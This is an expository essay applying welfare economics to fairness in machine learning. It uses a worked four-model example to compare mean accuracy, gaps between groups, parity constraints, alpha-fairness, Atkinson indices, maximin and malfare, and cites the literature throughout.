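# Average performance versus equality between groups in machine learning: a welfare analysis

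## What is the choice between a better average and a smaller gap?

A machine-learning model finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a borrower will repay a loan, or whether a defendant will reoffend. Few such models work equally well for everyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, cite cancer-detection tools that miss more cancers in people with darker skin. Such a gap can come from training data that describe mostly white patients, from less complete health records for Black patients, or from faults in the medical technology used to collect the data. Whatever the cause, developers can often improve a model for the group it serves badly only by making it somewhat worse for the group it serves well. If the well-served group is much larger, the average usually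 falls. The developers then have to decide whether the smaller gap is worth the lower average.

Welfare economics, which studies how well off people are and how benefits should be distributed among them, has long dealt with this kind of choice. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, give income as an example. Governments probably all want more income overall, but they disagree about how much inequality to allow.

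### What the average counts

Three quantities describe the choice. Group performance is a model's average accuracy or error over one demographic group. Mean performance is the average over the whole population. The gap is the absolute difference in performance between two groups.

Suppose group A makes up 80% of a population and group B the other 20%. Then

mean accuracy = 0.8 × (accuracy for A) + 0.2 × (accuracy for B).

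Raising A's accuracy by one point raises the mean by 0.8 points, while raising B's by one point raises it by 0.2. So B has to gain four points to offset each point A loses. The smaller a group is, the less its accuracy affects the mean. If B were only 2% of the population, its accuracy could fall from 75% to 25% and the mean would drop by only one point.

Ordinary training has this weighting built in. A developer normally fits a model by minimising its average error over all the training examples, and Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, point out that this is the same as minimising a weighted sum of the groups' errors, where each group's weight is its share of the data. (If B's share of the data is smaller than its share of the population, B counts for even less in training than it does in the mean.)

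Each person counts once here, so nobody has deliberately given group B less weight. But Rosenfeld and Xu argue that counting each person once is already a position on how benefits should be distributed, because a planner could have chosen other weights. A high total can also be shared out in many ways. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) starts from the observation that maximising accuracy increases the number of correct predictions without determining who gets them.

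### Four models

Now give the developer four finished models to choose from.

| Model | Accuracy for A (80%) | Accuracy for B (20%) | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 75% | 91% | 20 points |
| Model 2 | 90% | 85% | 89% | 5 points |
| Model 3 | 97% | 76% | 92.8% | 21 points |
| Model 4 | 74% | 74% | 74% | 0 points |

The example assumes that a correct prediction benefits the person it concerns, and that the benefit is the same for each person. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but it's often false in lending or criminal justice.

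Among 1,000 people, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, Model 1 is right about 760 members of A and 150 of B, while Model 2 is right about 720 of A and 170 of B. With a switch from Model 1 to Model 2, group A loses 40 correct predictions and group B gains 20. Each member of B gains ten points and each member of A loses only five, but A has four times as many members, so the mean drops by two points. The groups' interests conflict, because A does better under Model 1 and B does better under Model 2.

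Model 1 has the higher mean only because of the group sizes. If A and B were equally large, Model 1 would average 85% and Model 2 would average 87.5%. Model 2 has the higher mean whenever group B makes up more than a third of the population, even though each model's accuracy for each group stays the same.

Model 3, by contrast, is more accurate than Model 1 for both A (97% against 95%) and B (76% against 75%). Economists call a change like this a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one group ends up better off and none ends up worse off. Yet the gap has grown from 20 points to 21, because A gained two points and B gained one. The ratio of error rates has grown more sharply, even though B's own error rate fell. Under Model 1 a member of B is five times as likely as a member of A to get a wrong prediction (25% against 5%), and under Model 3 eight times as likely (24% against 3%). These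 are group averages, whereas economists usually apply Pareto's test to individuals, and Model 3 may well be wrong about some people whom Model 1 got right.

Model 4 has no gap. It makes correct predictions for 592 members of group A and 148 members of group B, which is 168 fewer in A and two fewer in B than Model 1. This is an extreme case of what philosophers call levelling down, which means shrinking a gap by making the better-off group worse off without benefiting the other.

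The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable outcomes from which no group can gain without another losing. Of these four models, only Models 2 and 3 are on it. Model 1 is not, because switching to Model 3 would help at least one group without hurting the other, and Model 4 is not, because every other model is better for both groups. Choosing Model 3 over Model 2 gives group A seven more points of accuracy and group B nine fewer. This tradeoff arises only if one model has to serve everybody. A developer who could reliably and lawfully tell the groups apart might avoid it by using Model 3 for group A and Model 2 for group B, with accuracies of 97% and 85%.

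Models trained on real data can also miss the frontier. Tanji and colleagues trained a simple standard classifier on three samples of US employment data, with men and women as the groups, and added a penalty for unfairness that they increased in steps. In all three samples, the penalised models moved well away from the frontier, so a different model could have lowered the error for one sex without raising it for the other. Minimising error alone does reach the frontier under mild conditions, at a point determined by the groups' shares of the data.

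### Two ways to draw the frontier

Researchers also use "Pareto frontier" in a second sense that is easily confused with the first. The earlier frontier plots group A's performance against group B's, while *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) plots the decision-maker's benefit against a fairness score. On a chart of mean accuracy against the gap, none of the four models beats another on both measures, because each step from Model 3 to Model 1 to Model 2 to Model 4 lowers the mean and narrows the gap. Model 4 therefore looks like a reasonable option for people who care a great deal about fairness, and the chart doesn't show that both groups would be better off with any of the other models.

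(Wilms and Heitz don't insist on the gap as the fairness score. Their framework also accepts others, such as how well the worst-off group does, and with that score on the axis Model 4 would lose its place.)

In *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, Hu and Chen (2018) objected that setting accuracy against "fairness" reduces a process that involves many people's interests to a two-dimensional comparison.

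How much that loss of information matters depends on how outcomes should be ranked. Welfarism is the view that they should be ranked only by how well off people are in each one. A welfarist can still care about distribution by giving extra weight to gains for people who are worse off, using a formula called a social welfare function. But welfarists almost always accept that a change is an improvement if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off, so they will prefer Model 3 to Model 1 regardless of the gap.

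A parity constraint works differently. It is a requirement that some rate, such as the rate of errors or of favourable decisions, be equal or nearly equal across groups. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, give the general form, which in simplified notation is

|average of g over group A − average of g over group B| ≤ ε,

where g is the aspect of performance that the rule covers and ε is the largest difference it tolerates. A smaller ε makes a stricter rule. Let g be accuracy, and suppose the developer picks the most accurate model that passes. With ε at 21 points all four models pass, and the developer picks Model 3. Tighten ε to 20 and Model 3 fails, so the choice falls on Model 1, which is worse for both groups. At 5 points the choice is Model 2, a real gain for group B. At zero only Model 4 passes.

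Four models are a small set to choose from, and a developer with more options might find an equal model far better than 74%. But the small set doesn't fully explain the awkward step from 21 to 20. Hu and Chen proved that, for one common type of classifier, a stricter fairness constraint can leave both groups with worse outcomes. They concluded that always preferring the "more fair" classifier conflicts with the Pareto principle.

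### How fairness came to mean a small gap

Designers of school and employment tests faced this choice before machine learning researchers did. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the debate from the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which researchers tried to define mathematically when a test discriminates. By 1973 Nancy Cole had proposed that a fair test should accept the same proportion of the people who would succeed, whatever group they belong to. Three years later Petersen and Novick argued against any form of parity between groups. They thought that it failed in practice and could legitimise the discrimination it was supposed to correct, and they wanted test users to maximise expected utility instead, with a high value on reducing disadvantage. Research on formal definitions of test fairness largely stopped soon afterwards, without agreement.

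Computer scientists took the problem up again decades later. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) set the task of finding a classifier with as much accuracy and as little discrimination as possible. They measured discrimination as the gap between groups in the rate of favourable decisions, not as a gap in accuracy. In their toy dataset of ten job applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women got a favourable decision, so the discrimination was 40 percentage points. They said that the two aims conflict, and that one can usually reduce discrimination by giving up some accuracy.

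The difference became a public dispute in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry, ProPublica found that COMPAS made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, so it had hardly any gap by the measure in the table above. But it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The tool's defenders replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for either race. Computer scientists then proved that no tool can meet both standards, except in unusual cases such as perfect prediction or groups that reoffend at equal rates.

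Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that certain error rates should be equal across groups. One version of their rule is Cole's criterion from 1973. They also showed how to adjust a finished model to meet the rule with the smallest loss of usefulness. They wanted parity partly because of incentives, which a static table can't capture. Under their rule, a lender whose model does well only on majority applicants is supposed to bear the cost of that itself, which gives it a motive to collect better data and improve the model for minority applicants.

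Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, then recast the problem as constrained optimisation, in which a decision-maker maximises some objective subject to a parity rule. Their objective was public safety in bail decisions. The best policy without a parity rule holds every defendant to the same risk threshold. Meeting the rule generally requires a different threshold for each race, which reduces public safety. This became the standard view, and in 2023 Mittelstadt and colleagues described most of the field as defining fairness as a smaller gap between groups while preserving as much of the original accuracy as possible.

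Economists and philosophers objected on several grounds. Mittelstadt and colleagues noted that researchers tend to report the gap but not each group's results, so a reader can't tell whether the gap closed because one group improved or because the other got worse. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness should mean an equal chance of a benefit or the least harm to the least advantaged, since these aims can lead to different choices of model. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argued that most definitions of fairness protect the decision-maker. In Kasy's example, a company's algorithm passes over Black employees because it predicts that they will have family members to care for, and an economist finds no bias because the algorithm is maximising profit as intended. Kasy would consider how the decisions affect people's welfare, and would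 normally give more weight to those who are worse off.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it for that group without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged one. Model 1 fails this test if a five-point loss for group A is reasonable. Model 4 passes because it is equally accurate for every group, so an objection to it would need a different basis. Rules that require equality are still the most common form of fairness criterion in the literature, according to Wilms and Heitz (2026).

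## How does a social welfare function weigh the average against the gap?

Many formulas could serve as a social welfare function and give each model a single score. Economists narrow them down with axioms, conditions they think any acceptable formula should meet.

### Three axioms and what they leave open

*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from three axioms that recur throughout this literature.

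Anonymity means that the score depends on how well off people are, not on who they are. When groups differ in size, each group therefore needs a weight equal to its share of the population. Cousins (2021) points out in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* that, with these weights, dividing a group into equally well-off subgroups doesn't change the score. If two groups, A and B, were instead weighted equally regardless of size, dividing A into two groups would raise its total weight from half to two-thirds.

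Under the Pareto principle, which economists also call monotonicity, the score has to rise with every Pareto improvement.

Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, the score should rise when a planner moves some benefit from better-off people to worse-off people and keeps the total the same, as long as the transfer doesn't reverse who is ahead, a condition that *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states explicitly. Starting from Model 1 (95% for group A and 75% for group B), lowering A by one point offsets raising B by four. The result is 94% and 79%, with the mean still at 91%, and by this principle it is better than Model 1.

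Switching from Model 1 to Model 2 loses 40 correct predictions for A and gains only 20 for B, so it is not a transfer of this kind. The three axioms therefore rank Model 3 above Model 1, and every other model above Model 4, but they don't determine whether Model 2 is better than Model 1 or Model 3. To rank Model 2 against those two, somebody has to decide how much loss is acceptable to help the worse-off group.

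### The main formulas

Write p_A and p_B for the groups' shares of the population (0.8 and 0.2) and u_A and u_B for their welfare, which the example still measures by accuracy. The utilitarian function is simply the mean:

W = p_A × u_A + p_B × u_B

The mean satisfies anonymity and the Pareto principle. But it fails the strict Pigou–Dalton principle, because a transfer that keeps the total the same doesn't change the mean.

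Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, describe two further axioms that lead to a more flexible formula. When two outcomes are compared, people who are equally well off in both shouldn't affect the comparison. And multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number shouldn't change the ranking. A theorem by Debreu and Gorman shows that, among continuous functions, these conditions leave a single family. Engineers call it alpha-fairness, and economists associate it with Anthony Atkinson:

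W = [p_A × u_A^(1−α) + p_B × u_B^(1−α)] / (1 − α), when α is not 1

W = p_A × ln(u_A) + p_B × ln(u_B), when α = 1

α (alpha) is the degree of inequality aversion. When α is 0, the formula gives the mean. When it is 1, the formula ranks outcomes by their geometric mean, which Rosenfeld and Xu present to machine-learning readers as Nash welfare. Cousins proved that the Pigou–Dalton principle rules out negative values of α, which would favour wider gaps.

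One extra point of accuracy for a member of group B adds (u_A / u_B)^α times as much to the score as one extra point for a member of group A. Under Model 1, the ratio of accuracies is 95/75, or about 1.27, so a point for a member of B counts 1.27 times as much at α = 1, 2.6 times at α = 4 and 3.3 times at α = 5.

A generalised Gini function uses rank instead. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, line up the participants from worst-off to best-off and give the largest weight to the worst-off:

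W = w₁ × (lowest welfare) + w₂ × (second lowest) + …, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ …

As long as every weight is positive, the function obeys the Pareto principle. One function in this family is mean × (1 − Gini), which is an average weighted by rank and uses the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality. If each person is assigned their group's accuracy, this formula gives group B 36% of the weight while B has the lower accuracy, compared with 20% in the mean.

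Maximin, which people associate with the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at the worst-off group:

W = min(u_A, u_B)

Maximin is the limit of alpha-fairness as alpha grows, and of the generalised Gini as all the weight moves to the lowest rank. If group A gains and the worse-off group B stays where it is, the maximin score doesn't change, so Ogryczak (2008), in *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation*, warns that maximin can have several optimal solutions, some of them Pareto-inferior to others. The score is also unaffected by a transfer from the best-off group to a middle one. Leximin fixes both problems by comparing the worst-off groups first, then the next worst-off if they tie, and so on.

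### What a gap costs in points of accuracy

Alpha-fairness scores are hard to interpret on their own. At alpha 4, for example, Model 1 scores −0.469 and Model 2 scores −0.474. The equally distributed equivalent converts these scores back into familiar units. It is the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would give the same score as the actual unequal distribution.

To find it, suppose that both groups have the same accuracy e. The shares add up to one, so the score is e^(1−α) / (1 − α). Setting this equal to the actual score and solving for e gives

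e = [p_A × u_A^(1−α) + p_B × u_B^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)),

or the geometric mean when alpha is 1. Because e rises whenever W rises, both give the same ranking. Cousins reaches the same formula by another route, by requiring welfare to have the same units and scale as the things that go into it.

If alpha is above zero and there is a gap, e is lower than the mean. The Atkinson index, I, is the shortfall as a proportion of the mean:

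I = 1 − e / mean

Rearranged, this becomes

e = mean × (1 − I).

So welfare is the average, reduced to account for inequality. For Model 1 at alpha 5, e is 88.7% and the mean is 91%, so the index is 2.5%. Someone this averse to inequality would sacrifice up to 2.3 points of mean accuracy to eliminate the gap.

*Tax Salience* (2026) proves that no other index of inequality could take Atkinson's place in the formula. Suppose that E is a measure of equality that equals 1 when everyone has the same, and that mean × E always ranks outcomes as the welfare function does. If we replace an unequal distribution with one in which everybody gets e, welfare doesn't change, so mean × E doesn't change either. In the equal distribution, E is 1 and the mean is e, so the product is e. The product must therefore also be e in the original distribution, which means that E there is e divided by the mean, or 1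 − I.

The markdown grows faster than the gap. Model 2's gap of 5 points is a quarter of Model 1's, but at alpha 1 its markdown is 0.02 points of accuracy, about a seventeenth of Model 1's 0.39. For small gaps the markdown is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so these functions barely penalise a small difference between groups.

A low index may therefore reflect a low alpha as much as a fair model. *Fairboard* (2026), a framework for checking how evenly healthcare models perform across patients, uses an Atkinson index with inequality aversion set at 0.5. At that setting, Model 1's 20-point gap would be equivalent to losing only about 0.2 points of mean accuracy.

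### Ranking the four models

At alpha 0, Model 1 beats Model 2 by 91% to 89%. At alpha 1 the scores are

Model 1: 0.8 × ln(0.95) + 0.2 × ln(0.75) = −0.041 − 0.058 = −0.099

Model 2: 0.8 × ln(0.90) + 0.2 × ln(0.85) = −0.084 − 0.033 = −0.117

and Model 1 still wins, because −0.099 is the higher number. At alpha 4 the exponent 1 − α is −3. The formula then divides the sum by −3, so the model with the smaller sum has the higher welfare:

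Model 1: 0.8 × 0.95⁻³ + 0.2 × 0.75⁻³ = 0.933 + 0.474 = 1.407

Model 2: 0.8 × 0.90⁻³ + 0.2 × 0.85⁻³ = 1.097 + 0.326 = 1.423

Model 1 wins again, though narrowly. At alpha 5 the exponent is −4 and the order reverses:

Model 1: 0.8 × 0.95⁻⁴ + 0.2 × 0.75⁻⁴ = 0.982 + 0.632 = 1.614

Model 2: 0.8 × 0.90⁻⁴ + 0.2 × 0.85⁻⁴ = 1.219 + 0.383 = 1.602

The switch happens at an alpha of about 4.7. The table shows each model's score under the main rules. For alpha-fairness, it uses the equally distributed equivalent so that all the scores are in percent.

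| Rule | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Ranking | Group that does better under the first choice than under its rival (Model 2 or 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (alpha 0) | 91.0 | 89.0 | 92.8 | 74.0 | 3, 1, 2, 4 | A |
| Alpha 1 (Nash) | 90.6 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 74.0 | 3, 1, 2, 4 | A |
| Alpha 4 | 89.2 | 88.9 | 90.9 | 74.0 | 3, 1, 2, 4 | A |
| Alpha 5 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 90.3 | 74.0 | 3, 2, 1, 4 | A |
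| Alpha 8 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 74.0 | 2, 3, 1, 4 | B |
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | 87.8 | 88.2 | 89.4 | 74.0 | 3, 2, 1, 4 | A |
| Maximin and leximin | 75.0 | 85.0 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 2, 3, 1, 4 | B |

Model 4 ranks last in every row, and Model 1 never ranks first. When all four models are available, the choice is therefore between Model 3, which is better for group A, and Model 2, which is better for group B. Under alpha-fairness, the preferred model changes at an alpha of about 7.5.

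The threshold of 7.5 is high because alpha works on ratios, and accuracies of 95% and 75% are close together as a ratio, so it need not reflect an extreme aversion to inequality. If random guessing would be right half the time, a developer might count only accuracy above 50%. Model 1 then gives group A 45 points and group B 25, and Model 2 already beats it at an alpha of 2. Aggregating errors instead of accuracies would also change the thresholds. A value of alpha therefore means little unless people know which quantity it applies to.

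### Why a wider gap can't outweigh a gain for every group

Model 3 ranks above Model 1 in every row of the table even though it has a wider gap between groups. This ranking follows from a general result with a short proof.

If a welfare function's score rises whenever one group's welfare rises and the others' stays the same, then every Pareto improvement raises the score, whether the gap between groups narrows, widens or stays the same. This follows from making the improvement one group at a time. Each step raises the score if the group gains and leaves the score unchanged if it doesn't, and at least one group gains.

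Alpha-fairness meets the condition because its score rises with group A's welfare at a rate of p_A × u_A^(−α), which is positive however large alpha is. A high alpha gives A's gains very little weight, but those gains never lower a model's score. Maximin is a borderline case, because gains to the better-off group can leave its score unchanged, but no Pareto improvement lowers it.

Inequality indices lack this property. Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference with four models that affect five people. One gives each person a benefit of 0.8. Another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Any index that measures only inequality favours the first model, although four of the five people do better under the second and the fifth loses just 0.02. The welfare measures that Heidari and colleagues propose favour the second. (This isn't a Pareto improvement, so a sufficiently inequality-averse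 function would disagree, and maximin does.)

Heidari and colleagues proved that alpha-fairness and the matching Atkinson index give the same ranking when the mean benefit is fixed. They also trained five types of classifier on the COMPAS data and ranked them by both measures, using a mild inequality aversion of 0.2. The two rankings were identical, which they had expected because the classifiers' mean benefits were similar (between 0.89 and 0.97).

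### Subtracting the gap from the mean

A developer might prefer a simpler formula that rewards accuracy and penalises the gap directly:

S = mean − λ × gap

Here λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. While group A is ahead, the gap is u_A − u_B, and the formula becomes

S = (p_A − λ) × u_A + (p_B + λ) × u_B.

If λ is smaller than p_A, the better-off group's population share (0.8 in the example), both weights are positive and the score rises with each group's accuracy. At a λ of 0.16, the formula is identical to mean × (1 − Gini) in the example. If λ exceeds p_A, the weight on u_A is negative, so lowering group A's accuracy raises the score even if group B gains nothing.

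Suppose λ is 1. Model 1 scores 91 − 20 = 71. If the developer lowers the model's accuracy for group A from 95% to 75%, the mean drops to 75% and the gap disappears. The score rises to 75, though 160 more people in every 1,000 get a wrong prediction and nobody in group B is better off.

Group B also loses a point under Model 4, so Model 4 needs a slightly larger penalty to overtake Model 1. Model 1 scores 91 − 20λ and Model 4 scores 74, so Model 4 scores higher when λ exceeds 17/20, or 0.85. It overtakes Model 3 when λ is about 0.9, ties with Model 2 when λ is 3, and ranks first above that.

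The limit on λ depends on which group is ahead. If the smaller group, B, had the higher accuracy, a λ above 0.2 would make its gains count against the model. A developer who doesn't know which group will be ahead would have to keep λ at or below the smaller group's share to avoid penalizing gains.

Ogryczak derived such limits for eight measures of inequality, using groups of equal size. For the largest gap between any two of m groups, the limit is 1/m. With two groups that is one half, which is also the better-off group's share. For the standard deviation, the limit is 1/√(m − 1). Beyond its limit, each formula can lead to a choice that is worse for some group and better for none.

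More established formulas can have the same flaw. Amiel and Cowell (1997), in *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity*, examined functions that economists had built from the mean and the Gini coefficient. One of them multiplies the mean by (1 − Gini) / (1 + Gini). For three people with incomes of 4,500, 4,000 and 3,500, the score is 3,579. If the highest income rises to 4,600 and the others stay the same, the score falls to 3,572. Under the simpler formula, mean × (1 − Gini), the same change raises the score from 3,778 to 3,789.

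The trouble arises because the deduction for inequality can grow faster than the mean when the better-off group gains. Alpha-fairness also subtracts something from the mean, but without this problem. Amiel and Cowell note that monotonicity lacks universal support as a principle of welfare. A large λ puts a negative weight on A's gains, which someone who thinks that inequality is bad in itself may accept.

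### How to choose alpha

*On the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson, 1970) shows that if two distributions have the same mean and their Lorenz curves don't cross, every inequality-averse function of the standard type ranks them in the same way, so we don't need to choose among them. (A Lorenz curve plots the share of the total that goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on.) The comparison is harder when the mean changes too, as it does between Models 2 and 3.

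Axioms do little more than rule out negative values of alpha. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, trace arguments for particular values back over 70 years. In 1950 John Nash derived the rule that corresponds to alpha 1 from axioms about how two parties should settle a bargain, and later economists reached the same rule by modelling the bargaining process. But patients whose scans go through the same model haven't bargained with one another, so it's not obvious why a bargaining solution should apply to them.

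Another approach is the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules for a society before they know who they will be in it. Someone choosing among the four models this way would have an 80% chance of belonging to group A and a 20% chance of belonging to group B. They would pick the highest mean if they didn't mind risk, but otherwise they would give up some of the mean as insurance against ending up in B, and alpha measures how much. *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (Liang and Lu, 2024) gives an example with two equally likely positions, in which a chooser who values outcomes by their square root prefers a guaranteed 2 to an even chance of 1 or 3. A chooser with unlimited aversion to risk considers only the worst position, as Rawls recommended.

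This argument has a gap when it is applied to accuracy. A model is either right or wrong about a given person. If being right is worth one fixed amount and being wrong another, the chooser wants the best chance of a correct prediction, whatever their attitude to risk. That chance is the mean accuracy, so every value of alpha gives the same ranking. The rankings can differ only if the chooser cares specifically about which group they land in. Liang and Lu model this as a two-stage lottery. The first draw decides the person's group and the second decides everything else, and the chooser can be more averse to risk in the first draw than the second. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) has a similar structure for income, with one parameter for aversion to inequality between people from different circumstances. Using group accuracies in the formula therefore assumes that differences between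 groups matter in a way that differences between individuals within a group do not. There may be good reasons for this assumption, such as a history of discrimination, but they don't follow from the veil of ignorance.

Alpha could also come from the public. Hu and Chen point to research that infers welfare weights from existing social policies or from people's answers in surveys and experiments. Heidari and colleagues mention two experiments on attitudes to risk and inequality. The title of one, by Carlsson and colleagues in 2005, raises the question of whether people are averse to inequality or just to risk. If people are averse only to risk, their answers are weaker evidence of how they want a planner to treat others. Estimates based on income also don't transfer easily to accuracy, because doubling an income of 20,000 and doubling an accuracy of 40% are very different changes.

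*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) describes a rule with a different parameter, which may be easier to discuss. The rule gives priority to everyone whose welfare is within a distance Δ of the lowest. Its formula is (n − 1) × Δ plus the sum, over n people, of whichever is larger, the person's welfare minus Δ or the lowest welfare. Applied to the four models, with each person counted at their group's accuracy, the rule selects Model 3 when Δ is 5 points and Model 2 when Δ is 10 points. People without training in economics could argue about whether 10 points is a reasonable distance. One weakness, which Chen and Hooker acknowledge, is that only the lowest welfare within the priority range affects the score.

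When people can't agree on a single value of alpha, a developer can report the values at which the preferred model changes. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* found that the welfare implications of its estimates depend on the assumed aversion to inequality. In the four-model example, Model 3 is preferred when alpha is 1 or 5 but not when it is 10, so people who disagree about whether alpha should be 1 or 5 can still agree on the model.

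### Is any choice neutral?

Critics can fairly object that whoever sets alpha imposes a moral view on everybody the model affects. The same objection applies to the plain average, where alpha is 0, and to a parity constraint, which requires somebody to decide which groups to compare, which rate to equalise and how large a difference to tolerate.

A choice between models implies a weight on each group's correct predictions. Anyone who switches from Model 1 to Model 2 is treating a correct prediction for a member of B as worth at least two for members of A. Model 2 makes 56 fewer correct predictions for A than Model 3 and 18 more for B, so choosing it over Model 3 implies a weight of at least 3.1. Hu and Chen proved a general result for a planner who has a fixed supply of favourable decisions to hand out. For any set of decisions that comes from minimising a classifier's errors, with or without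 a fairness constraint, there are weights on individuals that would lead the planner to the same decisions. Their result doesn't cover correct predictions, which aren't in fixed supply, and no positive weights could justify choosing Model 4.

According to Chen and Hooker, the advantage of a welfare function is that its users have to state and defend the trade-off they make. They show how to write parity measures as welfare functions too, but these functions do not account for the total benefit.

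Liang and Lu asked whether parity constraints might follow from some welfare function. In their example, two groups of patients are equally large, and an algorithm's only information about a patient is their group. In one group 90% need treatment, and in the other 10% do. Treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second is the right decision for 90% of each group, so there is no gap in accuracy, and this choice is the best one at every value of alpha. But it violates equalised odds, the rule that patients with the same medical need should have the same chance of treatment whichever group they belong to. The algorithm can satisfy that rule only by treating both groups at the same rate, and its decisions are then right for 50% of patients on average, whatever the rate. Even if the rule allowed some difference in the chance of treatment, the welfare-maximising choice would violate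 it at any tolerance below 100 percentage points.

They then proved that for every welfare function of this type and each of four common parity constraints, there is some population in which the two lead to different decisions. They don't conclude that parity constraints are misguided, and in some populations the two approaches agree. But a parity constraint meant to apply everywhere needs a justification other than the welfare of the groups as these functions measure it.

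## What should count as a benefit to a group?

A social welfare function takes people's welfare as its input, and so far the four-model example has used accuracy as a stand-in. But most people want an accurate prediction only for the treatment, loan or release that may follow from it, and a mistake can harm one person much more than another.

A model can also accurately predict the wrong quantity. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs but predicted healthcare costs instead. As a result, fewer Black patients received the support they needed. If hospitals spend less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, a model can predict costs equally well for both groups and still send help to the wrong people.

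Even a developer who measures benefit by performance has to decide whether to count correct predictions or mistakes. This choice makes no difference to the mean, but a large one once the evaluation includes inequality aversion.

### Counting mistakes instead of correct predictions

Developers usually train a model by minimising its loss, a number that gets larger as predictions get worse. Welfare functions take benefits as inputs, so Cousins proposed malfare, a counterpart for harms. Malfare combines the groups' losses into one number, which the developer tries to minimise.

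Most of the axioms are the familiar ones for welfare, applied to losses. But the Pigou–Dalton principle needs turning round, so that making losses more equal, with the same mean, never increases malfare. Cousins also requires malfare to keep the units and scale of the losses: doubling every loss doubles malfare, and if every group has a loss of 1, malfare is 1. Only one family of formulas, the power means, meets all these conditions:

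M = [p_A × e_A^p + p_B × e_B^p]^(1/p), with p ≥ 1

Here e_A and e_B are the groups' error rates, p_A and p_B are still their shares of the population, and p without a subscript is the exponent. The formula has the same form as the equally distributed equivalent, whose exponent (1 − alpha) is never above 1. When p is 1, malfare is the mean error. As p grows, the group with the higher error rate counts for more, and in the limit only that group counts.

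Model 1 has error rates of 5% for group A and 25% for group B, and Model 2 has 10% and 15%. At p = 1, Model 1 wins by 9% to 11%. At p = 2 the order reverses:

Model 1: √(0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.25²) = √0.0145 = 0.120

Model 2: √(0.8 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.15²) = √0.0125 = 0.112

| Malfare, in percent | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (mean error) | 9.0 | 11.0 | 7.2 | 26.0 | Model 3 |
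| p = 2 | 12.0 | 11.2 | 11.1 | 26.0 | Model 3, narrowly |
| p = 3 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 14.1 | 26.0 | Model 2 |
| Limit (worst-off group only) | 25.0 | 15.0 | 24.0 | 26.0 | Model 2 |

Model 2 overtakes Model 1 at a p of about 1.7 and Model 3 at a p just above 2. With accuracies, the same switches required alphas of 4.7 and 7.5.

The two scales differ but are easy to compare. Preventing one error for a member of group B reduces malfare by (e_B / e_A)^(p−1) times as much as preventing one for a member of group A, so p − 1 plays the same role as alpha does for accuracies. The switches occur when p − 1 is about 0.7 and 1, far below the corresponding values of alpha, because group B's error rate under Model 1 is five times group A's, while group A's accuracy is only 1.27 times group B's.

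A developer can't get the same results from accuracies by choosing a higher alpha. At p = 2, an error avoided for a member of B counts five times as much under Model 1 as one avoided for a member of A, which corresponds to an alpha of about 6.8. For a weaker model that is right for 60% of A and 50% of B, the ratio of error rates is 50/40, so the weight is only 1.25. That corresponds to an alpha of about 1.2, so no single alpha fits both cases. Cousins shows that minimising malfare and maximising welfare match only at the two extremes, where the planner looks at the mean or at the worst-off group.

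Turning a loss into a benefit means subtracting it from a constant, and the choice of constant affects how models compare. Accuracy, for example, is 1 minus the error rate. If we subtracted the error rate from 10 instead, the two groups would score 9.95 and 9.75 under Model 1 and would look almost equally well off. As the constant grows, the ranking of models approaches their ranking by plain mean, whatever the value of alpha. A constant of 1 seems natural for error rates, but some losses, such as the squared error of a predicted income, have no upper limit and so no natural constant.

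Malfare is also easier than welfare to estimate from limited data. Suppose everyone in one group gets a benefit of 1, while in an equally large second group 1% of people get 1 and the rest get nothing. Welfare, measured as the geometric mean of the two group averages, is √(1 × 0.01), or 0.1. A random sample of 100 people from the second group has a 37% chance of including nobody who benefits, which would make the estimate of welfare zero. An error of 0.01 in the group's average would then cause an error of 0.1 in welfare. The error in estimated malfare, however, can't exceed the largest error in any group's estimated loss.

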